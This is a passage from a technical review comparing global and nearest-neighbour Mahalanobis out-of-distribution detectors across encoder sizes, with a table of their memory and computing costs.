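With the largest encoders, the two detectors are within 0.5 points of each other on all four tasks. Barkley and colleagues conclude that detector choice matters less as encoders grow, but the evidence for this trend is weaker than the evidence for the near-tie at the largest size. On CIFAR-10 and CLINC150, the detectors differed little at any size. On ImageNet-200, the global detector led by 9.3 points with the small encoder, trailed by 3.7 with the medium one and led by 0.5 with the large one. The gap narrowed steadily only on SST, where the global detector was good from the start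 and the local one caught up.

Better embeddings improved detection more than changing the detector did. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance with the total covariance rose from 83.8% with the 2021 network of Ren and colleagues to 97.0% with the large DINOv3 encoder.

These results are compatible with the gains from local variances on bird and flower images. Barkley and colleagues also tested the original DINO transformer, the same kind of encoder that Ahmadian and colleagues used. With that encoder, the global detector beat ReSCOPED by 89.5% to 81.9% on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. But the tasks differ, and ReSCOPED is not a neighbourhood covariance method. None of these studies repeated the bird and flower tests with DINOv3, so it is unclear whether local variances still help with stronger encoders.

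### Memory and computing time

A global detector can discard the training embeddings after fitting, while a nearest-neighbour detector has to keep some or all of them. The table shows the storage needed for ImageNet's 1.28 million training images with 768-dimensional embeddings, at four bytes per number.

| What the detector stores | Memory |
|---|---|
| Total covariance | 1.2 MB |
| Shared covariance and 1,000 class means | 4.3 MB |
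| All training embeddings | 3.9 GB |
| All embeddings, with a diagonal covariance for each | 7.9 GB |
| All embeddings, with a full covariance for each | 1.5 TB |

A detector can avoid storing local covariances by computing them for each new input, but this requires a second neighbour search. An exact search through all the embeddings takes about a billion multiplications per input, compared with about 1.4 million for the shared covariance. This is practical for smaller datasets. Ahmadian and colleagues scored about 33,000 tissue images against 131,000 training images in about four minutes on an ordinary processor, or about 7 milliseconds per image.

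Storing fewer points saves far more memory and time than changing the covariance. On the pharmaceutical datasets, *Mahalanobis PatchCore* reduced peak memory from 37.4 to 8.2 GB and the time per image from 8.2 to 0.06 seconds, but a Euclidean control that stored equally few patches was about as fast. On one of these datasets, the original PatchCore matched the Mahalanobis version's AUROC of 97.4% using only 500 of the 3,801 training images. With those 500 images, it needed 9.2 GB and 1.4 seconds per image, compared with 8.1 GB and 0.07 seconds for the Mahalanobis version.

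ReSCOPED needs no stored embeddings either. Its diffusion model has about 8 million parameters (32 MB) and trains in two minutes on one graphics card. A full covariance matrix for the 2,560-dimensional embeddings of the largest Qwen3 model takes almost as much memory (26 MB). Scoring one input with ReSCOPED adds 5.4 milliseconds.

The adjusted covariance of Guo and colleagues requires little extra memory but more time. Computing embeddings for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images took 218 seconds. The standard Mahalanobis scores took another 3 seconds, and the adjusted scores took 17. The published algorithm inverts a new matrix for every input, although the adjusted distance requires only the inverse of the shared covariance, which a detector can compute once.
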